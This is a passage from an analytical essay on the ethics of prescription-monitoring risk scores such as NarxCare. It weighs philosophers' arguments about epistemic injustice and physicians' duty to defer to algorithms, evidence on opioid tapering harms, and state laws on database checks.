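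Pozzi argues that physicians now treat the risk score as a marker of the patient's credibility. They believe the score over the patient by default, so the patient's denial cannot outweigh it and the patient's knowledge plays no part in the decision. Pozzi thinks this is unjustified, partly because a pattern found across a population does not settle whether one member of it is misusing opioids. Patients also lose the chance to contribute information about themselves. And no individual physician can correct a misleading score that every physician sees, whereas colleagues can notice and correct one prejudiced doctor. Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, adds that the score affects judgments of credibility whether or not it is accurate in the particular case. On this view, even an accurate score can contribute to wronging a patient.

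The evidence that physicians do treat scores this way is thin. Pozzi cites a 2017 study by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrisome database profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Pozzi also draws on interviews by Hildebran and colleagues, in which one physician described "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the database secret from patients as far as possible. Another would leave the room, pull up the report and confront any patient who seemed to be lying.

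These interviews show that monitoring data can turn a consultation into an interrogation. But the clinicians were talking about database profiles and reports, and a list of four recent prescribers is much better evidence of what a patient has been doing than a three-digit score. Kathryn's story suggests that a score alone can make a physician stop trusting a patient, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

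### Burns, Gillett and Nguyen reply

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on Pozzi's paper. In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns objects that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms apply to physicians too. Nobody can inspect a doctor's biases on a given day, or rerun a doctor's judgement to see whether it comes out the same. A formal system could be transparent, consistent and repeatable, and its designers could keep it neutral on chosen characteristics of the patient. Burns calls a system "rigorous" if people can interrogate it at least as fully as they could reasonably expect to interrogate a person doing the same task. Such a system could help correct physicians' prejudices.

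In Burns's account, the system is meant to supplement what physicians and patients know. Burns does not claim that a sufficiently accurate system would deserve more credence than a patient's denial, though the argument could be extended that way. Burns also concedes that current opioid scores may not be rigorous. The ORS is not rigorous, because its coefficients are secret, though a Narx Score comes closer.

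*Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) replies to two other commentators, Gillett and Nguyen, but not to Burns. Gillett had accused Pozzi of idealising ordinary clinical practice. Pozzi agrees that testimonial injustice is common without software, but argues that the scores spread it more widely and make it harder to contest. The scores also leave physicians with little independent evidence for siding with a patient whose account contradicts the score.

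That answer would not work against Burns's ideal system, which people could contest. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) offers a better one. Some of what a physician needs to know in pain management, such as the patient's living circumstances, can come only from the patient, and better metrics would not supply it. This seems right, and it limits what even a rigorous score could replace. A good model might estimate a patient's risk of overdose better than the patient can, but it would have no similar advantage in judging how much pain the patient is in.

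Nguyen argued that the main problem is automation bias, which Pozzi had mentioned but not developed. Pozzi answered that automation bias is a psychological attitude that training should correct, but that even a critical physician would find it extremely hard to go against a high score, because the law requires physicians to follow the system's recommendations. This overstates the law, since most states require physicians to check the database, and NarxCare's scores don't recommend anything. Physicians may still have reason to fear the consequences of ignoring a high score.

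But that fear is a problem for Pozzi's own diagnosis. Suppose a physician is convinced that a patient is honest but refuses the prescription to avoid an investigation. The patient has been wronged, perhaps badly, but it is hard to call this testimonial injustice because nobody doubted the patient's word. A physician who trusts the score too much, as Nguyen describes, fits Fricker's definition better than the frightened physician in Pozzi's reply.

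Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, doubts that overtrust is enough either. A physician who disbelieves a patient out of automation bias may be reasoning badly, but on Fricker's account this is not clearly an injustice unless it stems from prejudice, and Hummel complains that writers on health care tend to assume the prejudice without demonstrating it. Pozzi could answer that institutions can exclude people without anyone deciding to, an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom the original paper quotes. On that broader view, an injustice doesn't require prejudice in the individual physician, but it still requires that patients receive less credibility than they deserve. Whether they do depends on how good the evidence against them is.

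### An honest patient and a concealing one

Suppose a patient denies misusing opioids, is telling the truth and has a high score. How far should the physician believe the denial? Suppose also that 10 percent of comparable patients misuse their drugs, and that a high score is three times as common among those who do. The factor of three comes from version 1 of the ORS, which, by Bamboo Health's figures, flagged people who died of an overdose three times as often as people who did not. Nobody designed that score to detect misuse, so three may well be generous. Then:

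odds of misuse = (10 ÷ 90) × 3 = 1 to 3

That is a probability of 25 percent, so a physician who gave the score the weight it deserved would still think the patient was probably honest.

The denial itself should change the physician's mind very little, because most people who misuse opioids would deny it too. A specific explanation can change it much more, but a physician who stops at the score won't hear one. Suppose the patient says that the many prescribers all work at one clinic, where patients see whoever is on duty, and a phone call confirms it. If such a confirmed explanation were ten times as likely from a patient who does not misuse opioids as from one who does, the probability of misuse would fall to about 3 percent.

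Even a careful physician may have some doubts about an honest patient, because the evidence is incomplete. This is bad luck for the patient, but it isn't unjust as long as the physician keeps listening. It becomes unjust when the physician treats a 25 percent chance of misuse as a near certainty.

Suppose a patient says that nobody else is prescribing them opioids, but the database lists prescriptions from four other physicians in the past two months. The physician should disbelieve the statement after checking that the entries belong to this patient. Pozzi would agree, since a note in the original paper says that physicians may disregard testimony when they have valid reasons to distrust it. Here the valid reason is the prescription record, and the score adds almost nothing to it.

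The physician should not then disbelieve everything else the patient says. Someone might hide prescriptions because they have an addiction, because earlier doctors left severe pain untreated, or because they fear being cut off, and the pain could be real in all of these cases. Hummel discusses the philosopher David Coady's suggestion to separate the claims on which a person is likely to be wrong from those on which others unjustly disbelieve them. This patient has lost credibility about prescriptions but not necessarily about pain.

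If the physician had refused this patient because of the score, without opening the record or asking anything, the suspicion would still have been correct. A false statement deserves no credibility, so there would be no testimonial injustice in the strict sense. But the physician would have treated the patient as an object to collect data about rather than a person who could explain something, which Fricker calls epistemic objectification. This does not depend on the score being wrong, so Pozzi's claim that patients can be wronged even when the score is accurate holds in this narrower form.

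Disbelief can also make honest patients harder to recognize. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the philosopher Kristie Dotson's term "testimonial smothering" for when speakers cut their own testimony short because they do not expect the listener to take it in. A patient who could have explained the four prescribers may say nothing, and the silence will look like concealment. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio present this as a plausible effect of NarxCare and do not cite measurements of it.

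### Whose categories describe the pain?

In the earlier paper that retells Kathryn's case, Pozzi makes a second charge, hermeneutical injustice. This is Fricker's name for the disadvantage people suffer when their society's shared concepts don't let them make sense of an experience or explain it to others. Before doctors recognized postpartum depression, for example, women who had it had no name for what was wrong and often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. People can also suffer this injustice when a concept exists but misdescribes them.

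Pozzi argues that opioid scores meet three conditions for it:

- The system has an unwarranted privilege in fixing what words mean. Addiction has a medical definition, but a high score comes to stand for it on the basis of measures that patients and physicians never agreed to.
- Patient and physician understand the situation less well and find it harder to talk about.
- The result disadvantages people who are already marginalized, such as those with a history of addiction.

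Pozzi calls the combination "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Fricker's remedy is for the listener to make a special effort to understand. Pozzi thinks this remedy fails here because the physician depends on the same score. Pozzi also considers physicians partly victims, since they answer for decisions they had little chance to shape.

A woman with endometriosis may see a gynecologist, a surgeon and several emergency physicians in a year. She would call this a long search for relief, but NarxCare displays it as multiple prescribers and overlapping supplies. If the consultation is spent explaining her score, the physician may never learn what the pain stops her from doing or which treatments have helped.

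The first condition depends heavily on NarxCare being a black box. Pozzi wrote that the company did not disclose its data sources, and suggested that the system's self-learning might be changing what a high score means. But the ORS is an ordinary regression with published inputs, and a Narx Score is calculated with simple arithmetic. A physician who has read the manual can tell a patient that the score reflects three pharmacies and some overlapping prescriptions, and that none of this amounts to a diagnosis. The physician can still apply the medical criteria for addiction.

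Other parts of the argument would hold even if the company published everything. A patient can ask the state to correct a false entry, but neither the patient nor the physician can enter an explanation as an input to the score. The communication problems could also persist, because a physician could still keep the score from a patient.

Pozzi's charge of testimonial injustice is stronger than her charge of hermeneutical injustice, which fits Kathryn's own case poorly. According to Pozzi, Kathryn worked out that her score was high because her sick pets needed strong medicines, which had ended up on her record. She had all the concepts she needed to explain this, but could not clear her record or find a physician willing to prescribe. That is closer to testimonial injustice, or simply to having nowhere to appeal. When the hospital discharged her, she was bewildered because nobody had told her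 the facts, not because she lacked words for them.

### Who gets a high score for innocent reasons

A patient with cancer may get opioids from an oncologist, a surgeon and a palliative care team. Someone badly hurt in a car crash may get them from an emergency department, a surgeon and a pain clinic. A rural patient may have to fill a prescription two towns away if the nearest pharmacy runs out. Physicians who treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness will therefore be more suspicious of some groups than others, even if all groups misuse opioids at the same rate.

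The best-known case that the scores discriminate is the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022). Oliva argues that scores are probably inflated for women and racial minorities with complex pain conditions, for poor, uninsured and rural patients, and for people with disabilities, mental illness or addiction, because the inputs that raise a score are more common in these groups. People in poverty or without good insurance often have to pay cash or travel a long way for care, and Oliva says the algorithms count both as risky. *Dosing Discrimination* adds that racial minorities are more likely than white patients to have criminal histories, and that women are more likely than men to report sexual trauma and seek treatment for it.

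Oliva predicted this from presumed inputs and did not measure anyone's score, and some of those inputs now look doubtful. Bamboo Health denies ever having used criminal records or histories of sexual assault. It does not list distance or method of payment among the inputs for the Narx Scores or version 1 of the ORS. Version 2 uses gender, but it adds points for being male. Women could still get inflated scores in other ways, for instance if they see more specialists, but somebody would have to check. Oliva's prediction about addiction looks stronger now than in 2022, because medication for opioid addiction has become the most heavily weighted input.

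Pendo and Oliva (2024) argue that patients could challenge such treatment as disability discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programs, and a 2024 federal rule applies it to clinical algorithms. Chronic pain and past addiction can both be disabilities, so these laws often protect the patients most likely to have high scores. Version 2 of the ORS might be the easiest to challenge, since it directly raises a patient's score for receiving treatment for a disability.

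Few disparities have been measured. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a 2021 study by Delcher and colleagues in which 20 percent of the patients flagged for apparent doctor and pharmacy shopping had a cancer diagnosis. Cancer is an obvious innocent explanation for seeing many doctors, though it does not rule out misuse.

Hummel points to another result from the pharmacy study by Cochran and colleagues, which tested the narcotic score against a questionnaire on substance use. Patients whom the score over-flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. This is unsurprising, because people in severe pain tend to take higher doses and opioid dose is the most heavily weighted input. The score therefore casts most doubt on patients who may have the best reasons to need opioids.

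The questionnaire, however, relied on the patients' own answers. "Over-flagged" therefore means that the score was high and the patient reported little risky use. If some of those patients concealed misuse, their high scores were correct, but the study still classified them as over-flagged. To learn whether the score or the patient's account is more accurate, researchers need a third source, such as drug tests or later diagnoses.

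Hummel argues that because the score is inaccurate, NarxCare causes epistemic injustice by displacing clinicians who know more than the score reflects. That is a good reason to give clinicians and patients more weight, but it isn't the evidence of prejudice that Hummel asks others to provide.

There is even less evidence on race. McElfresh and colleagues found no published analysis of how the ORS performs for different groups. Pozzi argues in *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2025) that epistemic injustice is not reducible to bias, so even a score that was equally accurate for everyone could still lead physicians to discount what patients know about their own pain.

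### Physicians without a score

Patients did not get a fair hearing before the scores existed either. Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, more often than they do men's, and a study by Trawalter and colleagues that links the undertreatment of Black patients to false beliefs about how much pain they can bear. Many of the physicians in the sciatica study relied on how truthful the patient seemed, which may depend on accent, dress or skin color. If a hospital switched NarxCare off, its physicians would go back to relying on cues like these.

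Burns has a point in this respect. Two patients with identical prescription histories in the same state get the same Narx Score whatever their race, but a physician may judge them differently. For a Black patient with an unremarkable record and a suspicious doctor, the database may be the best evidence available. Some of the emergency physicians in the studies by Baehren and Weiner became more willing to prescribe after seeing a patient's record.

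But scoring every patient by the same formula helps only if their histories are comparable, and illness, distance and clinic staffing all make them differ. A score also may not replace a physician's prejudices. A doctor who already distrusts a patient may read a middling score as confirmation and overlook the same score in a patient who seems respectable. An experiment could test this by showing physicians identical records and scores while varying the patient's race and gender, but no one appears to have run it.

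Pozzi claims only that other people can more easily correct physicians' mistakes about credibility, not that physicians judge it well. That is true for patients who can find a second doctor. But if the first doctor's doubts came from a score, the second will see the same number. A hostile note in a shared medical record can follow a patient in a similar way, though the second doctor can call the person who wrote it and ask what happened.

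## Moral dependence: from a score to a duty to comply

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement. Her conditions included sciatica and avascular necrosis, in which bone loses part of its blood supply. She told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. As she remembers it, he answered, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had been unable to get the opioid Percocet before, but nobody had mentioned a score. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reported her story in 2023, giving only her side of the conversation.

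He could have meant several things by "can't." NarxCare displays scores and the clinician decides what to prescribe, so the software did not stop him. The hospital may have had a rule against giving opioids to patients above some score, or he may have lacked the authority to make an exception. In either case, somebody else had made the decision before Amirault arrived. He may have feared for his license. Or he may have meant it the way people say they can't lie to a friend, because he thought it would be wrong to give her an opioid given her score.

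If he meant it in this moral sense and was right, the score gave him a duty to refuse, whatever he thought of her pain. He would then be morally dependent on the system, because its output, not his own reasons, would determine what he ought to do. Some philosophers argue that clinicians can end up in this position.

### The argument for a duty to comply

The 2025 paper by Pozzi and colleagues calls a physician's epistemic dependence harmful when being unable to check an output on the spot creates a moral obligation to comply with it. They are not recommending obedience. They think the situation is bad for physicians and that better design of the workplace could prevent it. Two of the three set out the reasoning in an earlier commentary, Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*. It runs roughly as follows:

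1. An AI system is arguably the most advanced technological support a physician has.
2. The physician therefore has a prima facie moral reason to follow its recommendation, meaning a reason that decides the matter unless something outweighs it.
3. Only solid independent grounds could justify departing from the recommendation.
4. The physician often cannot get such grounds on the spot, because the system is opaque, the setting limits what anyone can find out, and time is short.
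5. Departing would therefore be a moral risk that the physician cannot justify then and there.

A physician in this position still signs the order, but has very little room to think critically or take real responsibility for it.

Their example is a medical AI system that Hyland and colleagues built for intensive care, which predicts circulatory failure so that staff can intervene early. Suppose it raises an alarm about a patient who looks stable. The doctor cannot inspect the model and may have only minutes. If she ignores the alarm and the patient collapses, "he looked fine to me" is a poor defence. If she responds and nothing is wrong, she has lost a little time and perhaps ordered an unnecessary test.

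The argument is convincing in this case, but partly because responding to a false alarm has little downside, which the five steps leave out. If the system recommended open-chest surgery, being unable to check the recommendation would hardly oblige anyone to follow it.

The 2025 paper limits its claim to life-critical care, where a wrong decision can kill within minutes or hours. Opioid prescribing is occasionally this urgent. For example, a patient who is already drowsy and breathing slowly should not get more morphine, but staff can see these signs at the bedside without a three-digit score. Most opioid decisions are less urgent, and the harms of prescribing or withholding the drugs take days or months to appear.

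### Does the argument fit an opioid score?

*Best available support.* The most technically advanced tool a physician has isn't necessarily the most informative. The prescriptions behind a Narx Score appear on the same page as the score and contain more information than it does. The ORS adds something that the prescriptions don't show, but the evidence that it predicts deaths is weak, and simple "red flag" rules seem to do about as well.

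In their 2026 paper on disagreements between clinicians and AI, Pozzi and colleagues argue more generally that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that other writers move too quickly from good performance to treating a system as an expert. They mainly criticize Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who honors her "epistemic obligation" will align her verdict with a superior system's. Bjerring and Busch allow that a practitioner's know-how may excuse her from following the system, but she must justify the exception.

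That is close to the burden of proof in the third step above, so the two papers, which share a lead author, are in some tension. They are consistent if the 2025 argument is conditional, so that a duty to comply arises only where a system really is the best support available. On that reading, the duty is rare if such systems are rare.

*A recommendation to follow.* An alarm about circulatory failure tells a clinician to go and look at the patient, but a Narx Score of 632 doesn't indicate any particular action. Bamboo Health told KFF Health News, and states in its manual, that its tools should never replace physicians' decisions. So a clinician who complies with NarxCare on the company's terms opens the prescription record and talks to the patient. If the nurse practitioner refused Amirault because of the number alone, he went against the company's instructions, and it was he or his hospital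 who decided that "high" meant "no opioids."

Despite Bamboo Health's disclaimers, a high score displayed beside the vital signs may still feel like a recommendation to clinicians.

*Solid independent grounds.* Pozzi and van den Hoven write about assessing the system's output against reasons that don't come from the system, which suggests grounds for thinking the output wrong. But a physician can also fully accept an output and still have good reason to act against it. Even if the nurse practitioner had believed everything the score implied about Amirault's past prescriptions, her diseased hip, which surgeons were planning to replace, was a reason to treat her pain. He could recognize that reason on the spot without knowing anything about how the software works.

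The intensive care example obscures this possibility because responding to the alarm protects the patient's life, and the patient has no competing need to be left alone. When the warning is about opioids, the patient's need for pain relief competes with it from the start.

The grounds a physician needs for ignoring a score should also depend on how good the score is. Ignoring a system that had been right in thousands of similar cases would require very strong grounds. A score based on weak evidence is only a weak reason to comply, which ordinary knowledge of the patient can outweigh.

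Amirault was waiting for a scan, so someone could presumably have opened her record or called her surgeon before she left the building. The woman from the earlier example, whose doctor has treated her chronic pain for eight years, has even more time. Neither case resembles a collapse in intensive care, where there may be no time to find out more before acting.

The ORS is a harder case because a physician could not check it even with unlimited time, so on that point the argument holds even for a planned visit. But a physician who cannot tell whether a score is right can no more justify acting on it than ignoring it. The track record of a well-tested system would be a good reason to commit to complying in advance, but the ORS does not have such a record.

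Part of the argument still holds. A high ORS, even a dubious one, is a reason to read the prescriptions, ask about sedatives and offer naloxone. These steps place almost no burden on the patient, and a physician who skipped all of them would have little defense if the patient died. A score that nobody can check may well create a duty to take such precautions, but a duty to refuse treatment would need much more justification.

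### Epistemic enslavement

Van den Hoven's original claim, made in 1998, was stronger. He called users "epistemically enslaved" to a system when they depend on it epistemically and work inside an epistemic niche that it belongs to. Such a niche is a hurried, opaque workplace that meets four conditions, as the emergency department at night appeared to do. As Rooksby reconstructs the argument, enslaved users do not know the grounds for what they accept as true and therefore lack intellectual autonomy. Without it, they cannot decide independently what to do, or fully justify their decisions to anyone else. Moral autonomy requires both, so they have lost that too, and are not morally responsible for a disaster that the system's error leads to.

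On this view, a physician who wrongly turned a patient away because of a mistaken score might not be responsible at all. This fits poorly with the 2025 argument that the same physician has a duty to comply, since only a moral agent can have a duty. The two fit together better if the physician remains a moral agent but the system determines the physician's obligations. This version is also more worrying for patients, because a physician who feels obliged to turn them away may do so with a clear conscience.

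Rooksby objects that if van den Hoven were right, people would be responsible for far less than we ordinarily assume, because the conditions for enslavement are so common. The more interesting objections concern what users believe and what they are free to do.

Van den Hoven argues that users have no choice but to believe the system, because people can't simply choose their beliefs and training teaches users to regard the system as accurate. Rooksby answers that this doesn't follow. Drivers usually believe the petrol gauge, with good reason, but nothing compels them to. Users can also act on information they don't believe, as the air traffic controller who doubted the computer did. If the result is a disaster, users can say that deferring was rational in the circumstances, which may be a good defence but is different from having had no choice.

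This objection weakens the 2025 argument less than it weakens the original. A duty to comply concerns what physicians do, so a physician could have that duty even while privately thinking a score is nonsense.

Rooksby's point about discretion does apply to both. In one of van den Hoven's own examples, French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car after receiving inaccurate computer information that it was stolen. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were enslaved with regard to the information. But the information did not include instructions for dealing with a stolen car, and Rooksby assumes the officers could have responded less lethally. They are therefore answerable for the shooting, even if nobody can hold them responsible for believing that the car was stolen.

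Rooksby treats enslavement as a plea of ignorance and tests it with a standard from the philosopher Ronald Milo. Under this standard, ignorance excuses people only if they could not have avoided the act, given what they didn't know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know better. A physician who refuses treatment because of a misleading Narx Score usually meets neither condition. The physician could have read the prescriptions and, even without reading them, could have given a single dose under observation, started with another painkiller or asked a colleague. A physician misled by an ORS could not have known better, but could still have acted differently.

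Rooksby accepts that a user who receives an order from a system, and has no reasonable alternative, may have no real choice. A nurse practitioner whose hospital forbids opioids above a certain score is close to that position, and so, perhaps, is a physician who expects to lose a license for prescribing. But in these cases the hospital's rule or the threatened sanction removes the choice, not the score. In a hospital without the rule, the same score would leave the clinician free to decide.

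### When refusing is also a risk

The argument for compliance assumes that departing from the system is the risky choice. With opioids, however, complying could mean either declining to start a patient on a drug or cutting off a patient who has taken one for years, and cutting off a long-term patient can be dangerous.

The best-known evidence comes from *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021), which used insurance records of 113,618 people in the United States who had taken a stable daily dose of at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents for a year. The study compared periods after a dose reduction, or taper, with periods before or without one. The adjusted rates were 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after tapering and 5.5 otherwise (Healio, 2021), a ratio of 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.53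 to 1.85). That is about one extra event for every 26 patients followed for a year. Mental health crises, such as severe depression or a suicide attempt, roughly doubled.

The word "overdose" is a little misleading here because the measure also counted hospital visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021). Withdrawal is an expected effect of a dose cut. The risk was greater for patients who reduced their dose faster or started from a higher one.

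Physicians may also taper patients who are already in trouble. If a man starts drinking heavily and running out of tablets early, his doctor may reduce his dose, and he may then overdose because of the drinking. The records would show a taper followed by an overdose. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) compared the same patients before and after tapering. In the second year after a taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times the pre-taper rate, and the rate of mental health crisis was 1.52 times the pre-taper rate. This comparison controls for fixed differences between patients, but if a man's drinking got worse, his overdose would still appear to result from the taper.

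Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried harder to remove this problem by excluding anyone with signs of misuse and analysing the insurance records of 199,836 people as though they came from a trial. After about ten months, the estimated share with an opioid overdose or a suicidal event was 0.96 percent on a stable dose, 1.10 percent with tapering and 1.28 percent after an abrupt stop. The increase from tapering was statistically significant but small, about one extra event per 670 patients. The increase from stopping abruptly could have been due to chance, since few patients stopped that way. Dose mattered here too. Among patients taking 200 milligram equivalents or more a day, the shares were 1.25 percent on a stable dose and 1.64 percent with tapering, while among those taking 50 to 89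 there was no sign of harm.

I'd put more weight on the smaller estimate if the question were about long-term patients in general. But it is less informative about patients with high scores because, to exclude misuse, the study left out everyone with more than three prescribers, repeated early refills or medication for opioid addiction, and these are the people NarxCare tends to flag.

Deaths point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, studied 1,394,102 veterans with an opioid prescription, 2,887 of whom died of an overdose or suicide. (This is Elizabeth Oliva, who helped develop the veterans' risk tool STORM, not the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva.) Stopping was associated with a higher risk of death, and more so the longer the treatment had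 lasted:

| Length of opioid treatment | Risk of death after stopping, relative to not stopping |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 1.67 |
| 31 to 90 days | 2.80 |
| 91 to 400 days | 3.95 |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 |

The researchers did not know why each prescription had ended, and they warn against assuming that stopping caused the deaths. Death rates also rose just after patients started opioids, so the drugs were not safe either.

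Other results favor tapering. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed 12,866 people in southern California who had recently become long-term users of high doses. Those who began a taper within three months had about half the overdose rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.52, 95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82), though the estimate is rough because only 75 people overdosed. The patients in this study could have done better than patients elsewhere because they had not been taking high doses for long and were members of Kaiser Permanente, a health system with a broad program for reducing opioids safely.

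In *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality*, Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) found that rapid tapering in older Medicare patients was associated with 26 percent lower odds of overdose but 28 percent higher odds of dying from any cause. The higher odds of death may partly reflect how they measured tapering. They counted patients who filled no opioid prescription in the last month as having a dose of zero, and patients close to death may stop filling prescriptions because they are in hospital. Raising the dose was associated with higher odds of both outcomes than rapid tapering was.

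None of these studies looked at patients whose doctors cut their opioids because of a score. Their findings also have little bearing on someone like the man with back pain in the emergency department, if he isn't already taking opioids, because he has no dose to reduce. If his doctor refuses to prescribe them, he mainly loses pain relief. But a physician who stops opioids for the woman who has taken them for eight years, because her ORS reached 620, takes a moral risk at least as hard to justify "then and there" as the risk of continuing. The evidence doesn't show that she should stay on her present dose forever, but it does mean that physicians can't assume refusing is the safe choice when in doubt.

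### How much worse must the harm be?

Suppose a physician has 100 flagged patients in pain, and 3 percent of them would come to serious harm if they received opioids. Suppose also that refusing would prevent every one of these cases. By refusing all 100, the physician prevents three harms and takes pain relief away from 100 people. This is worthwhile only if

3 × (badness of the harm) > 100 × (badness of losing relief)

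so the harm has to be more than about 33 times as bad as the lost relief.

If the harm is death and the patient would lose only one night's relief from back pain, most people would say that refusal is justified. If the harm is a frightening but brief hospital visit and refusal would leave the patient in severe pain for years, it probably isn't. The 3 percent figure comes from the earlier estimate of the ORS's precision, which assumed that 1 percent of patients die. The real death rate is probably lower.

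It is also optimistic to assume that refusal prevents every case. Some patients will buy opioids on the street, and some of the deaths a score predicts would involve fentanyl that no physician prescribed. Refusal may also cause harms of its own. The required ratio is 1 divided by the net share of patients whom refusal saves from harm, and it changes quickly:

| Harmed if treated | Share of those harms that refusal prevents | Harmed equally badly by the refusal | The harm must be worse than the lost relief by |
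|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | None | 33 times |
| 3% | Half | None | 67 times |
| 3% | Half | 1% | 200 times |
| 3% | One third | 1% | No ratio is enough |
| 0.3% | All | None | 333 times |

In the fourth row refusal causes as much harm as it prevents, so the patients lose their pain relief for nothing.

These calculations compare refusal with ordinary treatment, but a physician usually has other options. If a smaller supply, naloxone and an early follow-up visit would prevent half of the harms, the added benefit of refusal is only preventing the other half, and the 33 becomes 67 again.

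Anyone who refuses treatment above a certain level of risk is acting as though the ratio were at least a certain size, even though nobody can measure "badness" on a scale like this and physicians don't do such sums at the bedside. The Veterans Health Administration extended its mandatory case reviews to patients whose predicted one-year risk was above 6.09 percent. This seems a sensible cut-off for a review, which places little burden on the patient. If a hospital used the same cut-off for stopping opioids, it would be assuming that an overdose or suicide attempt is at least 16 times as bad as losing the treatment, even if stopping prevented every such event.

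Better accuracy would not remove this assumption. Sensitivity and precision measure how many harms a cut-off catches and how many false alarms it raises, but not how many people it would be acceptable to leave in untreated pain for each death prevented. Two physicians could agree on every statistic about the ORS and still disagree about where to stop prescribing. In the 2026 paper, Pozzi and colleagues similarly describe accuracy as only one consideration in choosing a treatment, alongside attitudes to risk and what the patient says about living with the illness.

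A Narx Score cut-off of 600 picks out a small share of the patients in a state's database, based on how unusual their prescriptions are. The score doesn't even measure how likely these patients are to come to harm, let alone how bad it would be to leave them in pain. Patients would disagree about how bad the pain would be. One person waiting for a new hip might accept a small risk of overdose to be able to sleep, while another, who has lost a brother to opioids, might prefer the pain. A rule based on the score would treat them alike if both scored 632.

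## Legal and professional pressure on prescribers

Since January 2021, Indiana has required every practitioner to search the prescription database before prescribing an opioid or a benzodiazepine. The nurse practitioner who told Elizabeth Amirault that her score ruled out narcotics was subject to this requirement. It is separate from any requirement to document the search or act on the results, though people who say that the law makes physicians "follow" these systems tend to conflate the three.

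### Looking, recording and acting

Physicians in 45 states have some duty to check a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), according to *Mandatory PDMP Use*, an undated state-by-state list from PDMP TTAC, a federally funded center that advises the programs. The list has no entry for Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska or South Dakota, and Oregon's entry covers only pharmacists who prescribe pseudoephedrine. In 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts counted 41 states.

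Some of these duties are much wider than others. In New York, an emergency physician could give the man with back pain up to five days' supply of an opioid without a search, while in Vermont the same physician would have to search first. In many states, a physician would have to check the records of the woman who has taken opioids for eight years every three months. Alabama's medical board requires two checks a year for doses above 30 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day and a check at every prescription for doses above 90 MME a day.

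Nevada goes further than most states. Nevada Revised Statutes § 639.23507 requires a practitioner to "obtain a patient utilization report regarding the patient" before a first prescription and at least every 90 days during treatment, and to review it. If the patient already has a continuing prescription for the same drug, the practitioner "shall not prescribe the controlled substance unless the practitioner determines" that doing so is medically necessary. This duty to act on the record looks rather like the prima facie duty that Pozzi and van den Hoven describe, since the physician needs a reason to depart from the default. But the physician can check the existing prescription with a phone call, and still decides whether a new one is medically necessary.

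Fewer states require physicians to document their use of the database. Oklahoma requires them to note in the patient's chart that they opened it, and West Virginia requires them to document what they found there. The North Dakota Administrative Code's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Rule* requires practitioners to document that they received a report and how they assessed it. Documenting an assessment should encourage physicians to think about the report, but it also creates a record that a board or prosecutor can read years later.

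The federal rule *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (Federal Register, 2025) requires practitioners who prescribe buprenorphine for addiction remotely to first review the prescription monitoring database of the state where the patient is. In states that use NarxCare, this review may show an overdose risk score raised by the patient's earlier buprenorphine treatment.

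A broader rule followed at the end of November 2026, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) created special registrations for prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine, according to PDMP TTAC's *News & Events*. The DEA had proposed a nationwide database check but dropped it as impracticable. Registrants must instead search the patient's state, their own state, every state that has a reciprocity agreement with either, and any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. This may still involve many databases. PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024) reports that 36 of the 54 programs share data with more than 30 partners each, although one search can often cover several states.

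### Is there a duty to follow a score?

None of the rules on PDMP TTAC's list requires a physician to follow a score, and no such rule seems to exist elsewhere.

The North Dakota Administrative Code's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* names NarxCare as an approved tool for pharmacists who have to check a patient's history. The code also exempts optometrists from reviewing a patient's monitoring data if they obtain a report from a board-approved tool that "provides a risk-based score." The rule doesn't require optometrists to follow the score, but read literally, it excuses them from reading the prescriptions, which are the part of the report they could check. Optometrists prescribe few opioids, so the practical effect is probably small.

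Nevada requires a formal assessment of the risk of abuse when a patient takes a controlled drug for pain for more than 90 days. The Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health's *Prescribe365 pocket card* specifies an assessment "validated through peer-reviewed research." The narcotic Narx Score might qualify because of the pharmacy study by Cochran and colleagues, but the ORS would be less likely to. The physician must complete the assessment, but a high result does not forbid the prescription.

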